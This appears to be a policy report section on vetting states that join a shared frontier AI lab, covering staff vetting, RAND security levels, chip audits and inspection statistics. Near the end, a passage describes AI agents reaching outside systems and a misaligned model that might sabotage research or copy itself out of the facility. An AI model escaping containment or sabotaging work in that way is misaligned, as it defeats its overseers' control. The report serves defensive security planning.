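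For staff vetting, reviewers could borrow from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which describes how an AI company could protect itself against the most capable states. The standard sorts staff into five levels according to their access to sensitive models and systems. Vetting for the top two levels includes interviews with the person and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

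Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and suggest that companies may need government help. A lab owned by governments would have help from security services, which can search records that companies cannot see. But a candidate state's security service mainly checks whether people are loyal to that state. This gives the other members little protection if the candidate state itself wants the weights, since it would use its most loyal officials to take them.

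The number of people with access to the weights also matters. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless an organisation cuts this number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If each member of a twelve-member lab insisted on access for five of its own people, 60 people would have access.

### A published assessment of 24 countries

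Reviewers could get some of the evidence on laws and agencies from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers in Beijing led the work with a colleague at Cambridge. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave the country a tier on each indicator, from D up to A, with S above A.

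A country gets its tier by meeting stated conditions. On the indicator for control over deployment, it can reach tier A or S only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. This guards against rewarding countries for rules they don't enforce, but it also keeps a country out of those tiers if no system there has needed such action.

Sixteen of the 24 countries reached A or S for setting technical standards and eleven for safety research. Only six did so for reporting incidents and five for control over deployment. A lab would depend heavily on incident reporting and deployment control, and it should expect many candidates to be weak in them.

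A country could still reach the top tier on every indicator without showing that it could keep a lab's secrets. None of the 22 indicators covers the security of model weights, the vetting of staff, export controls or the number of chips in the country. The researchers also left out military uses of AI, which other members might worry about most.

The assessment relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. A government that tests models in secret therefore gets no credit. But a country can reach A for adversarial testing if its companies or universities publish two kinds of test results, even if its government cannot test a model at all. The researchers say their findings are not a ranking, and they give no country an overall score.

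The assessment is also limited to three of the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative: France, Germany and Italy. It counts EU regulations for all three, which makes their laws look more alike, though their enforcement may differ.

Members of a US-led lab might distrust an assessment led from Beijing, especially since China is among the countries assessed and Huawei and Tencent are among the contributors. But the conditions for each tier are public, so another team could repeat the work. The list of 130 facts could also serve as a first questionnaire for candidates, like the one the EU sends to applicants.

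### RAND's security levels

To assess data centres and networks, reviewers could use the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024 after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists measures that would probably stop them. The measures are cumulative, so a site at level 4 (SL4) also needs those listed for the three lower levels.

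| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal staff | Restricted software for using the weights, a programme against insider threats, attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, trial attempts to steal the weights, four independent layers of security |
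| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top level, not yet achievable. When Belfield described his US-led partnership, he judged that no company yet met even SL3. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a follow-up to RAND's work, proposes a national US effort to reach SL5.

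Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their more detailed standard for SL5 in March 2026. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so reviewers should be sceptical of a candidate that claims to have reached it already.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with built-in protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip makers do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks. A candidate cannot fix these weaknesses during a review, but reviewers could check its building plans and supply contracts to see whether it has started.

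A site's level also should not be an average of its strengths, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND points out that thieves can still steal the weights from a well-protected organisation if it keeps a less secure copy elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, the head of the task force that produced the SL5 draft said that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A visit to the main data centre would not reveal such a copy. Reviewers would have to search the organisation's logs for every transfer of the weights, but the logs might not record every copy.

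A site could also pass several yearly reviews while a foreign intelligence service knew how to break in through a software flaw that no one else had found. According to an earlier RAND study, when someone who develops attacks finds a new flaw, it typically takes five years for anyone else to discover it.

The experts also disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Reviewers can therefore check whether a site has the measures on RAND's SL4 list more reliably than whether those measures would stop a state.

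### Chip inventories and the Gulf exports

Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects. A state needs large numbers of them to train a frontier model, or to run a copied one for many users. Reviewers can compare purchase records with the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre. Belfield also proposes that auditors check whether anyone has tampered with the chips or smuggled them elsewhere.

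Reviewers could do some of this remotely. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a statement of its identity and the software it started with. A reviewer abroad can check the signature without trusting the computer around the chip. This works only for chips that the reviewers know about. Like nuclear inspectors with access only to declared sites, they could verify every declared chip and still miss an undeclared data centre.

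American chip exports to the Gulf are the closest working precedent for such security conditions. In November 2025 the United States authorised two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. That is about three times as many processors as the founders of the European Future AI Initiative are considering for their lab, although the types of chip may differ. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, approval depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

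*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor whether they complied. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (January 2026), Mohammed Soliman raised the idea of publicising the requirements, which suggests that they were not yet public. If so, outsiders could not tell whether "rigorous" meant regular counts of the chips or only written reports.

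A shared lab could still learn from the arrangement. The conditions continue after delivery, and the United States keeps some leverage because the companies will probably want newer chips later. But the US approvals impose the conditions on two companies, and a company can meet every requirement and still have to obey its own government.

Chips are also easier to monitor than weights, because a removed chip will be missing from the next count, while copying a file of weights leaves the original in place.

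For G42, reviewers could also start from the company's published safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 among twelve AI developers with such frameworks and identifies protecting model weights as one of their common elements. A framework only states commitments, so reviewers would need audits and access logs to check whether the company keeps them.

### Testing and containing models

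A member that helps decide whether a model is safe to release needs people who can test it. Reviewers could take a model whose dangerous abilities they already know and see how many the candidate's testers find. Reviewers would learn more from this than from a list of staff and equipment, but they would not learn whether the testers could recognise an ability that nobody has seen before.

The result would not stay valid for long. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse compared when three companies' safety frameworks required new tests. All three tied testing to growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. OpenAI's framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, these intervals would be about 3.6, 7.2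 and 9.3 months. A shared lab might need to check its members' testers about as often, because a team that can examine this year's models may not understand next year's.

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems, so the review should cover containment. Reviewers could put a harmless program inside the candidate's test network, have it try to contact a marked computer outside, and time how long staff take to notice and shut it down. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff, as well as leaders, be able to start an emergency pause. Reviewers could test this by asking a junior engineer to start one without warning the managers.

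Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as an insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. They expect many defences against foreign states to work against such a model too, and their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat. They also acknowledge that current methods cannot reliably detect malicious material in data a lab brings in from outside. Reviewers can check that a candidate holds new data in a separate area and screens it, but not that the screening would detect material planted by a skilled attacker.

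### How much a clean inspection proves

A candidate may have more sites than reviewers can visit. Suppose it has 20 sites, 2 of them deficient, and reviewers choose 5 at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose five sites out of 20, and 8,568 of them miss both deficient ones. The chance of visiting at least one deficient site is

1 − C(18,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 45%.

The reviewers are therefore more likely than not to miss every deficient site. They would have to visit 14 of the 20 sites to raise the chance of finding one above 90%. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every deficient site they visit. If they do so only 70% of the time, the chance of finding a problem in five visits falls to about 32%. If the candidate chooses the sites, as the host does in many voluntary reviews, the chance may be close to zero.

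Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, have a similar limit. Suppose a candidate passes 30 independent tests without a breach. The highest breach rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A system that one attack in eleven would breach has a 5% chance of passing all 30 tests. That breach rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. RAND describes the leading state hackers as able to run serious operations more than 100 times a year. Reviewers would need 299 tests without a breach to bring the upper limit on the breach rate below 1%.

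Even that figure would apply only to attacks like the ones in the tests. Thirty tests by the same team with the same tools are not really independent. The team would also lack the undisclosed software flaws, spies and stolen passwords that an intelligence service could use. The tests are still worth doing, because the candidate can repair the weaknesses that a breach exposes, and reviewers learn much more from a breach than from a test the candidate passes.

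### Ability and intention

All these methods help establish whether a candidate can protect secrets from others. The lab's members also need to know whether the candidate will take the secrets itself, which an inspection cannot show. RAND's levels describe attackers who have to get past the guards or corrupt someone inside, but a government that hosts the weights employs the guards, vets the staff and may own the building.

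The ability to stop a theft and the ability to commit one often go together, because they require much of the same knowledge. RAND notes, for example, that the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. A friendly government could therefore know of a weakness in the lab's systems and not report it.

Passing the review can even be a slightly bad sign. Suppose members think there is a 10% chance that a candidate intends to copy the weights. Suppose also that honest candidates pass the review 60% of the time and dishonest ones 80%, because the dishonest ones tend to have stronger intelligence services. After a pass, the chance that the candidate is dishonest is

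(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. If dishonest candidates pass at least as often as honest ones, a pass is no evidence of good intentions. A pass may still be useful, because it lowers the risk that someone else steals the weights from the new member.

Members can look elsewhere for some evidence of the candidate's intentions, such as whether it has stolen technology from its allies or broken the conditions on goods it bought. A clean record is encouraging, but the candidate may never have had access to anything as valuable as a frontier model, and its next government may have different intentions.

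They could also offer terms that an honest candidate would find easier to accept than a dishonest one, such as full use of the models without holding a copy. A state that only wanted to use the models would lose little by accepting. Refusal would not prove bad intentions, though, because a government might reasonably fear depending on a foreign data centre for systems its hospitals or armed forces had come to need.

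### Staged access, a single site and repeat reviews

Because a review cannot determine a state's intentions, a lab would have to limit what a dishonest member could take. With **staged access**, a new member might first use finished models over a network, then send researchers to work on older models, and only later work with the newest ones. Each stage would add to the member's track record, as handling classified documents does at NATO and the EU.

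A patient state may behave well in the early stages, until it reaches a model worth stealing. Suppose continued access is worth 100 to a state, and it sees an even chance that the others would catch it copying a model and expel it. Copying then carries an expected loss of 50, so the state will leave alone an early model worth 30 to it but copy a later one worth 80. Good behaviour in the early stages would still show that the state's offices and staff were competent, but it would be weaker evidence of restraint with each more powerful model.

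**Keeping the weights at one site** reduces the need to trust each member's data centres. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each protected set of systems with direct access to the weights should sit in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to send out 2 terabytes, which would give staff time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The limits might also make it impractical to train one model across data centres in several countries, so members could not easily contribute computing power from their own countries.

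A single site also does little to protect know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from model weights to the techniques behind them and identifies 44 ways these could leak. An engineer can reveal some techniques in a short conversation or by letting someone glimpse a screen. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete method, and at the highest levels it would also restrict travel and remote work. These measures would be hard to apply in a shared lab, since many states would join partly so that their researchers could learn. Members could also train an imitation of a model on its answers, even without access to the weights.

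The arrangement concentrates much of the risk in the host country, because the other members would have to trust it not to seize the weights or shut them out during a dispute. Reviewers would therefore need to examine the host more thoroughly than any other member, even if it were the founder that paid for most of the lab.

**Repeat reviews** update outdated findings and can catch some problems that a small sample missed. If reviewers visited five of the 20 sites at random each year, and the two deficient sites stayed deficient, their chance of having visited at least one of those two would rise from 45% after one year to 83% after three. Reviewers could also make some visits without notice and begin new reviews after events such as a change of government, the development of a much more capable model or the departure of a security chief.

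Frequent reviews cost money and take skilled people away from protecting the lab. They also give reviewers detailed knowledge of every member's weak points, which would make the reviewers an attractive target for spies. Reviews are also too slow to stop a deliberate theft, because a member can copy a model in the months between two visits. For that, the lab would have to rely on logs and alarms, which it could run itself at a single site instead of leaving them to the member's officials.
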